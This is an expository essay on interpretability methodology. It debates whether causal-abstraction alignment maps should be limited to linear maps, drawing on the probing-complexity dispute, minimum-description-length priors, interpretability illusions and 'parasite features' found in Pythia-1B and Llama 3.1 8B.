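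4. A preference for simplicity needs no empirical support.

If all four hold, researchers may keep to linear maps without first showing that networks encode their variables linearly.

The triviality theorem establishes the first premise for the class of all invertible maps. But that premise requires only some limit on flexibility, so the case for linear maps depends on the other three premises. Researchers debated very similar claims in 2019 and 2020, when they were discussing how complex a probe should be.

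### The dispute over probes

Probes, which predict a feature from a network's activations, share a weakness with alignment maps. If either is flexible enough, it can compute the answer itself.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the language models ELMo and BERT represent the grammatical tree of a sentence, in which lines connect related words. They looked for a matrix B such that, for the activations h_i and h_j of any two words,

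‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ the number of lines on the path from word i to word j.

They then rebuilt the trees from these distances. With BERT's best layer, they placed 82.5% of the lines correctly, compared with 59.8% for their strongest baseline, a version of ELMo that processed context with random weights.

Hewitt and Manning accepted that a deep neural network would almost certainly recover the trees more accurately than a matrix. They used a matrix because they hypothesized that some linear transformation turns distances between activations into distances in the tree. Linearity was part of the claim they were testing, and a poor score would have counted against it. In the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt concluded more generally that a probe can only be used to test whether a model encodes something in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

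Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the representation. Their main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The matching control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

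| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra flexibility went almost entirely into memorising. This is a reason to prefer the linear probe, but it comes from one task. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the simplest probe was 3.3 points less accurate than one with a hidden layer.

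Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that researchers should always use the most accurate probe. They took the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information I(T; R), the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the feature T. Any probe q gives a lower bound,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

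where H(T) is the uncertainty about the feature beforehand and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound, so limiting the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the feature. They also asked why researchers should penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

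Pimentel and colleagues' own argument shows the problem with placing no limit on the probe. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would teach us about the language and nothing about the network. The triviality theorem also assumes that activations differ in this way. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that researchers may really want to know how easy a feature is to extract, and called for a rigorous definition of ease, but did not attempt one.

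Simplicity also fails as the only criterion. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) found that the simplest probes almost always do better with one-hot vectors, which give each word in the vocabulary its own coordinate, than with BERT's activations. Even random vectors beat BERT by this standard. The usual probing tasks are easy enough that a word's identity mostly determines its label, and a one-hot vector makes that identity trivial to read. The paper proposed plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping every probe for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. Linear probes have no special status on such a plot, which shows how much accuracy improves with each increase in complexity.

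Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined a probe's accuracy and complexity into a single number, the description length. This is the total number of bits that a sender who knows the activations and labels transmits so that a receiver who knows only the activations can reconstruct the labels exactly. In the simplest version of the method, the sender transmits the probe and then whatever else the receiver needs. A more complex probe takes more bits to transmit, and a less accurate one requires more bits afterward to recover the labels.

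Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, with a large non-linear probe. In ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real labels and 91.9% for the random ones, but the description length was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. In the layer below, which has no information about context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real labels still had the shorter description, at 163 kilobits against 267.

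Researchers still use both control tasks and description lengths. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares 50 probes with control probes trained on shuffled labels, and all 50 do better on the real labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description lengths. But control tasks assume that the activations can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after a method that other tests had rated the most selective reached 74% on random labels.

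Sutter and colleagues write that probing researchers never resolved the dispute, and that the same trade-off now applies to alignment maps. They mention that Arora and colleagues had already applied control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024.

### A description length for alignment maps

Voita and Titov's method applies the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the best explanation of a set of data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data. The principle also applies to alignment maps. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

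Suppose a layer has 16 neurons, an algorithm has a yes-or-no output, and a variable occupies 8 coordinates. A receiver has the network and the base and source inputs, and needs the algorithm's output after each swap. A sender transmits an alignment map, the receiver performs the swaps in the network, and the sender then corrects the wrong outputs. The receiver must use the network, because otherwise the shortest message would be the algorithm itself.

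The cost of the map depends on its class:

- **Neurons.** There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 neurons out of 16, and log₂ 12,870 is about 14 bits.
- **Rotations.** A rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 parameters. But 28 of them only turn the axes within the swapped subspace, and another 28 only turn the axes within the rest, so they make no difference to the swap. That leaves 64 parameters, or 512 bits at 8 bits each.
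- **General linear maps.** The 8 directions that the swap ignores no longer have to be at right angles to the subspace. This adds another 64 parameters, for a total of 1,024 bits.

If a fraction e of the outputs are wrong, the corrections cost

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per test. At an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%, e is 0.1 and H(e) is about 0.469. A map with perfect IIA needs no corrections.

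Suppose the best linear map is a rotation with 90% IIA, and a non-linear map with 2,000 parameters, which take 16,000 bits to encode, reaches 100%.

| Number of tests | Rotation, 90% IIA | Non-linear map, 100% IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 512 + 4,690 = 5,202 bits | 16,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 512 + 46,900 = 47,412 bits | 16,000 bits |

The rotation gives the shorter description at 10,000 tests and the longer one at 100,000. The two are equal at about 33,000.

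Under a ban on non-linear maps, a researcher would choose the rotation however many errors it made. Below 33,000 tests, the ban and the prior lead to the same choice, so a researcher with little data can use the ban as a shortcut. Sutter and colleagues used 1.28 million interventions to train each map for hierarchical equality. With that many interventions and a 10% error rate, encoding the errors would take about 600,000 bits, which would be enough to encode a non-linear map with 75,000 parameters.

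The example also raises a problem for the claim that linear maps are the simplest useful class. Specifying a choice of neurons takes 14 bits and specifying a rotation takes 512, so a researcher who cared only about simplicity would never rotate. With the accuracies Geiger and colleagues found for hierarchical equality in 2023 (60% for neurons and 100% for a rotation), the rotation in this example would give the shorter total description after about 510 tests.

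Linear maps are therefore preferred for their fit as well as their simplicity. If trained networks kept each variable in its own neurons, the same preference for simplicity would favour neurons. Calling linear maps "useful" relies on the observation that rotations often succeed where neurons fail. Researchers who have accepted a map more than 35 times as complex because it fits better need a reason to reject an even more complex map that fits better still. The same trade-off appears among linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter and colleagues) found that rotations failed on tasks that need more flexibility, while more general linear maps made spurious alignments more likely.

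How much better must a map fit to justify one more parameter? Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, treats this as a problem in its own right, separate from how to measure simplicity and how to justify it. Two standard statistical criteria, known as AIC and BIC, give different answers. For a family of hypotheses with k adjustable parameters and n observations, the scores are

AIC: ln L − k

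BIC: ln L − (k/2) ln n,

where L is the probability that the best member of the family gives to the data, and higher scores are better. (Statisticians often write both with the opposite sign and a factor of 2.) At 10,000 tests, the rotation scores about −3,315 under AIC and the non-linear map −2,000, so the non-linear map wins. Under BIC the scores are about −3,546 and −9,210, and the rotation wins. Sutter and colleagues complain that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. It might be fairer to say that there are several, and that they disagree.

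### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Sober uses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to raise this problem for Rissanen's measure. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and the date is before 2050, or if it is blue and the date is later. "Bleen" is the reverse. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than "all emeralds are green until 2050 and blue after that". People whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" can state the second hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue", but they have to mention a change in 2050 to state the first. Every green emerald seen so far fits both hypotheses. We can stipulate that descriptions must be in English, but Sober points out that we then have to say why.

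The figures of 14 and 512 bits assume a language whose basic terms are the neurons. If the basic terms were the axes of some rotated system, choosing 8 of those axes would take 14 bits, and specifying a set of 8 neurons could take hundreds. Polar coordinates make a bigger difference. In the two-neuron network that stores a radius and a direction, no linear map isolates the radius, but in polar coordinates the radius is one of the two basic terms, and selecting it takes one bit. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues similarly object that description lengths for probes depend on a prior over probes, which a researcher can "hack" to favour some of them.

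The choice of language has a limited effect on a map's description length. Translating from one language to another takes a fixed number of bits, and the map's lengths in the two languages can differ by at most that number. A full rotation of 16 axes takes 960 bits, so switching between neurons and rotated axes can change the choice between neurons and a rotation, but not the choice between the rotation and the non-linear map at 10,000 tests, where the gap is almost 11,000 bits.

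But the non-linear map has a very short description in a language that includes it as a basic term. A researcher who rejects this language as contrived presumably thinks that networks do not work in those terms, which may well be true but is a claim about networks.

Counting parameters can also conflict with another common idea of simplicity, making few assumptions. Sober compares the straight line y = a + bx with the parabola y = a + bx + cx². The line has fewer parameters, but it is the parabola with the added assumption that c = 0. Linear maps are likewise a special case of invertible maps. "A linear map isolates the variable" is a stronger statement than "some invertible map isolates the variable", so it can't be more probable. A prior that favours linearity therefore has to compare linear encodings with strictly non-linear ones. Hewitt and Manning acknowledged how strong the linear claim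 is, describing what they were testing for as "an extremely strict notion".

### Does a preference for simplicity need evidence?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* likewise distinguishes simplicity as a rule of method from simplicity as a reason for belief. Practical reasons, such as rotations being easy to fit and invert, are enough to justify a rule of method. Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity needs empirical support to be a reason for belief.

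Sober argues that the evidence usually supports the simpler explanation, but that the strength of this support varies from one problem to the next. In one of his examples, two students looking out at a lake both think there is a boat with a red sail on the water. One boat is a simpler explanation than two, but how strongly the matching thoughts support it depends on the lake. If every boat there has a red sail, the students would have the same thought even if they were looking at different boats.

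For alignment maps, the relevant facts would be about networks. A layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can read a variable directly if the variable lies in a linear subspace. Alain and Bengio, as quoted by Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, gave a related reason for using linear probes, which is that a classification network has to end with activations that a linear classifier can use. This is a good reason to use them on the final layer, but a weaker one for earlier layers.

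Other facts about networks favour non-linear functions. The probe in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White et al., 2021) did better than Hewitt and Manning's linear probe in all six languages tested. It used a radial basis function kernel, which measures the similarity of two activations by how close together they are. White and colleagues explain the improvement by arguing that attention, which BERT uses to combine information from different words, roughly approximates such a kernel. They chose a non-linear function that suits the network, although the defender of linear maps uses the same criterion to justify linear ones.

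Defenders of a prior that lacks evidence can reply that some rule has to come before any data. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so the points alone don't determine which curve to choose. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, David Hume argued that all inductive inferences presuppose that the future will resemble the past, and that people rely on this assumption from habit, without rational justification. If so, past successes of simple hypotheses can't justify preferring simplicity, since extending those successes to new cases already relies on a presumption of the same kind.

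Some philosophers think the preference for simplicity needs no further support. Richard Swinburne, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that it is an ultimate a priori principle that simplicity is evidence for truth. In *Parsimony*, Sober mentions the related view that preferring simplicity is part of being rational, whatever the world is like. He takes seriously the possibility that "why prefer simplicity?" has no non-circular answer, just as "why be rational?" may have none.

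The reply establishes that inquiry needs some starting rule, but not that the rule is linearity. Someone can accept "prefer simpler maps" as basic and still ask why linear maps count as the simple ones for a network, when polar coordinates and radial kernels also have short formulas. A rule adopted before seeing the data can still be revised in light of them, and Hume's problem gives a researcher no reason to keep the 90% rotation after 100,000 tests.

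### Does enough data bring triviality back?

If data can outweigh the prior, then enough data might lead researchers back to the unrestricted maps that make causal abstraction trivial.

A more complicated map never catches up with a simple map that is perfect, because there are no errors left for it to remove. A rotation with 100% IIA takes 512 bits after ten tests and still takes 512 bits after a million.

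The prior can therefore distinguish between algorithms without banning nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to implement one of two algorithms for the same task. Linear maps gave perfect IIA only for the algorithm the network was trained to implement, while RevNets did almost equally well for both. Suppose that the rotation again takes 512 bits to describe and the RevNet 16,000. The description for the correct algorithm is then 512 bits long. The description for the other algorithm grows with every test until it reaches 16,000 bits, after which using the RevNet gives a shorter description. Both algorithms end up with a near-perfect map, but the map for the other algorithm takes about 31 times as many bits to describe.

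When every simple map makes errors, it matters how the complicated map achieves its accuracy. The map in the proof of the triviality theorem works like a lookup table, which needs one extra state for each input if the variable has two values. With 16 activations at 8 bits each, such a state takes 128 bits, while removing the errors of the 90%-accurate rotation saves 0.469 bits per test. If every test uses new inputs, the table grows by at least 128 bits per test, so it always takes more bits than it saves.

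The table can save more bits than it takes to describe if researchers reuse the same inputs. A thousand inputs can form a million pairs of base and source. Encoding the rotation's errors over all these pairs takes about 469,000 bits, while the table takes only 128,000. A map therefore has to be tested on new inputs, not just new pairs of old ones. Sutter and colleagues' RevNets for untrained language models failed such a test, which used new names.

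A map that generalises has a fixed complexity, because the same rule covers unseen inputs. Polar coordinates are such a map for the radius network, and researchers who switch to them after enough errors are using the prior as intended. But success on new inputs does not prove that the network itself performs the computation. On the hierarchical equality task, a RevNet reached over 80% IIA with an untrained network, even though the test inputs were new random numbers.

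A rule can replace the lookup table. The map tries possible inputs until one produces the current state, runs the algorithm, and picks the first unused state from which the network gives the required output. The rule covers every input and has a fixed length, although running it for a large network would take far too long. It is as trivial as the table because the algorithm runs inside the map.

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, addressed the similar problem of how to choose objectively between rival accounts of what a physical system computes. Each account consists of a function from states of the system to states of an abstract machine, and a function from inputs to the machine to interventions on the system. Whatever the machine would do under different conditions must have a counterpart in the system. Millhouse ranks the accounts by their Kolmogorov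 complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes them. This is close to a simplicity prior over alignment maps. It excludes no class of functions in advance and gives linear functions no special status. The main practical drawback is that no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers would have to use a substitute such as the number of parameters.

This criterion would heavily penalise the rule that runs the algorithm inside the map only if the program had to include a copy of the network. If the program could call the network externally, the rule might need only a page of code. A copy of a language model with 410 million parameters at 8 bits each takes about 3.3 billion bits, while a 512-dimensional subspace of a layer with 1,024 neurons takes about 2.1 million. If the copy is counted, a linear map with a 10% error rate would score better than the rule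 for roughly the first 7 billion tests.

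## Whether linear maps keep out false alignments

The linear restriction is meant to stop researchers from matching a network to an algorithm it does not use. It prevents some of the false matches that Sutter and colleagues obtained with RevNets, but a linear map can still produce a false match by combining two directions that the network keeps separate.

### An ignored direction joined to a dormant one

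Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. An input x gives the state h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input, although any other value would change the output.

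Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5. Copying h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Copying h1 gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, while copying h2 changes nothing because h2 is 0 for both inputs. If we instead rotate the axes so that one of them is the diagonal (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) and copy only that coordinate, h1 and h2 each increase by 2. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap has the same effect on the output as copying h3, but it doesn't change h3. The size of the change comes from h1, which has no effect on the output, and the output changes through h2, which is never active when the network runs normally.

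No input produces the state (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such departures from natural activations are common in practice. They tested three popular kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search (DAS), and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

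Makelov, Lange and Nanda then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues traced how this model records which of the two names in a prompt came first. The information travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons on a branch off this stream, seemed to play almost no part in carrying it. The MLP's output has 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity have no effect on the rest of the model.

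DAS nevertheless found a direction in this MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. The share of answers that flipped is in brackets.

| What the swap copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
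|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| All activations at that location | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the residual stream, all three swaps work. Here "ignored" means ignored by the three attention heads that read the name order, since every direction in the residual stream affects something downstream. In the MLP, removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect, and copying the whole MLP slightly strengthens the original answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

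They considered another explanation, in which the MLP holds two representations of the name order that normally cancel out. Copying the whole MLP would then do nothing, even though both representations are real. They thought this unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in every MLP between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

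### The reply

Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-authored both the published version of this paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), and the reply. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that a direction isn't flawed just because the network partly ignores it. They reason that inputs make activations vary in many directions, with no reason to avoid the ones that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation will usually have an ignored part too.

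They apply the test to h3, the direction that really carries x in the three-neuron network, by removing the part of h3 that doesn't affect the output. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part that remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the way to 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Restoring it to length 1 removes the problem, since the state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, although Wu and colleagues write that this would make the problem worse. The misleading diagonal then passes too, because its remaining part points the same way. At the reduced length, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h3. The test does not single out h3 in this network at either length, which supports the reply's conclusion but not all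 of its arithmetic. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that another choice of axes would make the diagonal look like the faithful direction. They rely on real networks having separate components, such as attention heads and MLPs, which a change of axes should not mix.

The reply also disputes the experiments, arguing that an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4.2% is a null result and that a researcher using this standard score would have rejected the MLP direction. Log-odds can mislead here because a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial effect still matters when several components contribute to one answer, since three components like this one would be enough to flip it.

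In a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, swaps changed many answers, for example from Paris to Rome. But each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to return the source's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. According to the 2024 version of the original paper, the effect does seem strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

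Neither experiment therefore shows a false alignment with high IIA on new inputs. Both sides agree that DAS works well in the residual stream, where they found the name order, with an IIA of 70% in Wu and colleagues' replication. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS there because no earlier component can bypass the residual stream.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues found false alignments in the residual stream itself, on inputs that the search had not seen. Two kinds of direction make them possible:

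- A **discriminative direction** separates the inputs into two classes. The activations of one class have a coordinate above some threshold δ_disc along it, and those of the other class are below −δ_disc.
- A **steering direction** controls an output. The network behaves one way when the coordinate along it is above a threshold δ_steer, and the other way when it is below −δ_steer.

A parasite feature is an apparent variable made by joining a discriminative direction to an unrelated steering direction. The network may use both directions for other purposes. For example, a language model may use a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and its number to choose between "is" and "are". Makelov and colleagues describe the special case in which the network ignores the first direction and never activates the second. The reply's defence of ignored directions does not answer the objection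 that the two directions are unrelated.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for gender (g) and one for number (n). Masculine subjects have g = −1 and feminine subjects have g = 1. All subjects are singular, with n = −1. The network gives a plural verb if n is positive, whatever the gender. The algorithm being tested is a deliberately absurd one in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs.

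Use the linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − 1.5g), and copy its first coordinate.

1. The masculine base (−1, −1) becomes (−1, 0.5).
2. The feminine source (1, −1) becomes (1, −2.5).
3. Copying the first coordinate into the base gives (1, 0.5).
4. Undoing the map gives g = 1 and n = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the verb is plural.

With the roles reversed, n falls to −4 and the verb stays singular. Both results agree with the absurd algorithm. Copying g and leaving n alone would never have changed the verb, but this swap keeps n − 1.5g constant, so n rises by 1.5 whenever g rises by 1.

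In general, copying one coordinate of a linear map has the effect

h_b → h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, r is the first row of the map's matrix and w is the first column of its inverse. The swap reads the difference between source and base along r, and writes it along w. In the example, r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1.5). The only requirement is that ⟨r, w⟩ = 1, so a linear map can read gender and write number, with as much amplification as it needs.

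### The conditions for linear maps and for rotations

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions under three conditions. There must be a discriminative direction for the input feature, there must be a steering direction for the output, and the classes must be far enough apart. The third condition requires that the directions are not parallel and that

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc).

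Here ε_gap is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold, ε_max is the largest coordinate of any state along the steering direction, and ε_spread is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction.

The third condition ensures that some amplification factor is neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose that g varies between 0.8 and 1.2 for feminine subjects and between −1.2 and −0.8 for masculine ones, and that a factor λ replaces the 1.5 in the map. Subjects of different genders differ in g by at least 1.6, so λ must be over 0.625 to raise n from −1 to above 0. Subjects of the same gender differ by up to 0.4, so λ must be under 2.5 to keep a swap between them from making the verb plural. Any λ between 0.625 and 2.5 meets both requirements.

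For two inputs of the same class, the proof shows only that the swap leaves the network on the same side of the threshold. This matches the algorithm if the network already gave the algorithm's answer. The network in the example doesn't always give that answer. A swap between two feminine subjects leaves the verb singular, but the absurd algorithm requires a plural. The match is therefore perfect only for swaps between genders. A network that already solves the task, like the one in the addition experiment below, doesn't have this problem.

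Rotations are more limited because r and w must be the same vector. If the swapped axis is at an angle θ to the gender axis, a swap from feminine to masculine raises n by

2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ,

which is at most 1. It can bring n from −1 to 0 but no higher, and the verb stays singular.

This protection depends on scale. If the genders were at −1.2 and 1.2, a rotation by 45 degrees would bring n to 0.2, and the verb would be plural. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with two stricter conditions in place of the third:

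δ_disc > ε_max + δ_steer, and ε_spread + ε_spread^SD < 2 ε_gap,

where ε_spread^SD is the largest difference within a class along the steering direction. The first condition means that the layer must separate the classes by more than the steering coordinate needs to move, since a rotation can't amplify the difference.

With λ = 1 in the example, a rule against unnatural states would reject the map with the parasite feature if it covered every swap, but not if it covered only swaps from a feminine source into a masculine base. Those swaps move the base to (1, 1), which could be exactly the state for "the women". The reverse swap leads to (−1, −3), which is much further from any natural state.

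### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B

Sutter and colleagues tested the absurd algorithm on Pythia-1B, a language model that handles gender and number agreement correctly. After "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", the model should continue with "is". They looked for a map that would make the woman's sentence continue with "are" and the man's with "is". They used 400 pairs of sentences to search for the map and another 50 to test it. They also trained the map so that swapping subjects of the same gender would leave the verb odds unchanged.

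They compared rotations, with one coordinate swapped, to a slightly larger class of maps. Maps in the larger class apply a rotation and then an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and only the first coordinate is swapped. The larger class gave strong control over the verb in many layers. Rotations alone had some effect, but less consistently.

Better control doesn't prove that an alignment is false, because a network may need the more flexible map. Sutter and colleagues therefore examined the plane formed by the two coordinates in layer 4, where the swaps worked best. They moved randomly chosen test sentences to points all over this plane and recorded how the odds of a plural verb changed. Along one diagonal, the masculine and feminine sentences form separate clusters, both in a region where the output hardly changes. Along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first,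 the output shifts towards singular verbs at one end and plural verbs at the other.

Moving a masculine sentence to the feminine cluster has almost no effect on the verb, though it should change the verb if the plane held a variable that controlled it. The swap affects the verb only when it copies one coordinate and keeps the other, which moves the sentence to a part of the plane where neither cluster lies. Similarly, in the two-neuron example, copying both g and n gives (1, −1), and the verb remains singular.

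As a control, the researchers used the same class of maps for ordinary number agreement, in which a plural subject does take a plural verb. Here the singular and plural sentences lie inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and the discriminative and steering directions can line up. This class of maps therefore doesn't always produce the right angle seen in the first landscape.

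In GPT2-medium, the best rotation shifted the odds towards the target verb by a factor of about 12, slightly more than the best map from the larger class. Restricting the search to rotations therefore gave no extra protection against false alignments in that model. In Qwen2-1.5B, rotations were weaker, with a factor of about 8 compared with about 17 for the larger class. These factors measure shifts in relative odds, so they don't show how often the target verb became the more likely one.

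### The carry digit in Llama 3.1 8B

The second experiment is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender determines verb number. The algorithm is the addition method children learn at school: add the ones digits, carry 1 if the sum is over 9, and add the carry to the tens. A mechanistic interpretability benchmark had listed the carry as a variable that Llama 3.1 8B might use.

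For example, the base might be 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. Swapping in the source's carry should change the base's answer to 81. Rotations don't do this reliably in any layer, even though the model solves over 99% of such problems. A rotation followed by a two-dimensional linear map succeeds, and works best in layer 20. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy could conclude that the model computes a carry and that rotations were too limited to find it.

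Three further results are evidence against that conclusion. The landscape has the same form as the one for gender and verb number. Problems with a carry and problems without one fall into separate clusters where the answer does not change, and the regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie along the other diagonal.

For their second result, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to change the answer by n instead of 10 whenever the carry differed. For every n from 1 to 9, the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible addition algorithm uses the carry to change an answer by 3. If the method works as easily with 3 as with 10, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry there.

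They also removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. So the model hardly needs the plane, although the drop is about two and a half times the reported spread of 0.13 points for random planes. The researchers add that language models can compensate for removed parts, so a small drop does not prove that the model doesn't normally use the plane.

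Together, the three results are strong evidence that this alignment is a parasite feature. The result for other values of n is the most convincing, since self-repair can't explain it. The model may still have a carry variable, stored non-linearly or in another place.

The verdict also depends on what "unrelated" means, which is the least precise part of the definition. Sutter and colleagues offer two signs that two directions are unrelated: they concern features with no causal connection in the training data, or moving along one does not affect the decision that the other controls. The first sign is clearly present for gender and verb number but absent for addition, where the carry determines the tens digit, so the addition case depends on evidence about the model's internals.

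### How small is the step beyond rotations?

Sutter and colleagues describe their class of maps as only marginally more expressive than rotations. The class adds just a 2 × 2 matrix, but this matrix makes a large difference when the swap copies a single coordinate. The effect of such a swap depends only on r and w, which lie in a common plane, as any two directions do. A rotation can turn that plane onto the first two axes, and the matrix can then set r and w freely, as long as ⟨r, w⟩ = 1. The class therefore contains every one-coordinate swap that any invertible linear map can perform.

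The experiments thus compare rotations with the whole class of linear maps, at least for one swapped coordinate. Whether a researcher finds a carry variable in Llama can depend on which of the two is allowed, so "We allowed only linear maps" is too vague a description of a method if it could mean either.

Parasite features make linearity less useful as a convention, because "linearly implements" can apply to an algorithm that joins unrelated parts of the network. Restricting the convention to rotations would exclude the carry alignment in Llama, but not the alignment of gender and verb number in GPT2-medium.

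A simplicity prior does not solve the problem either. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, as in Llama 3.1 8B, a one-coordinate rotation swap has 4,095 parameters and a general linear one has 8,190. At 8 bits per parameter, the linear swap takes about 33,000 more bits to describe. If the rotation does no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, correcting its errors takes one bit per test, so an accurate linear map gives the shorter description after a few tens of thousands of tests. The prior then favours the parasite feature, because predicting the outputs after swaps saves more bits than the extra parameters take.

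Even if the linear representation hypothesis is true, as the empirical reading supposes, linear maps can still produce false alignments, because parasite features depend on linear encodings. A linear map can join gender to the control of verb number only if each lies along its own direction. A network with 100 linearly encoded features, each able to steer its own output, has 9,900 ways to pair one feature with another's output, and any pair that meets the theorem's conditions can be mistaken for a variable. Evidence that a network encodes its features linearly is therefore a reason to search with linear maps, but it can't show that the network uses a variable found this way.

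## Evidence on how networks encode the variables they use

A search limited to linear maps can't show by itself that networks encode their variables linearly. If the search finds a variable, researchers report a linear encoding. If it finds nothing, they usually conclude that the network doesn't use the variable at that layer. Neither result counts against linearity, so reports of linear encodings would accumulate even if networks stored half of their variables non-linearly.

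Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness, syntax and game playing, and note that all of them assume linear transformations can identify the causal structure if there is any. Each success is still evidence about how the network encodes that variable, because a linear search can fail. But we can't infer from the successes how many variables the searches missed.

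Sutter and colleagues suggest in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that comparing several classes of maps on the same network can give some evidence of how it encodes a variable. In Pythia 410M, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of linear maps rose with the model's own accuracy during training, while the IIA of a large RevNet, a non-linear map, was almost perfect throughout. They thought this pattern suggested a linear encoding but could not formalize the inference.

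To make this argument formal, we would need to know how probable the pattern is if the encoding is non-linear, and that probability may not be small. A parasite feature requires only a direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. A model that has learned the task may well have both, however it stores the variable in between. Linear IIA could then rise during training whether the encoding is linear or not. The RevNet's score doesn't help distinguish the two cases, since it is just as high with random weights.

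### Rotations against single neurons

The first experiments with distributed alignment search (DAS) compared rotations with maps that leave the neurons as they are. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on a hierarchical equality task and looked for the two equalities in its 16-neuron first layer.

| Map | IIA |
|---|---|
| Rotation, 1 coordinate per equality | 0.88 |
| Rotation, 2 coordinates per equality | 0.97 |
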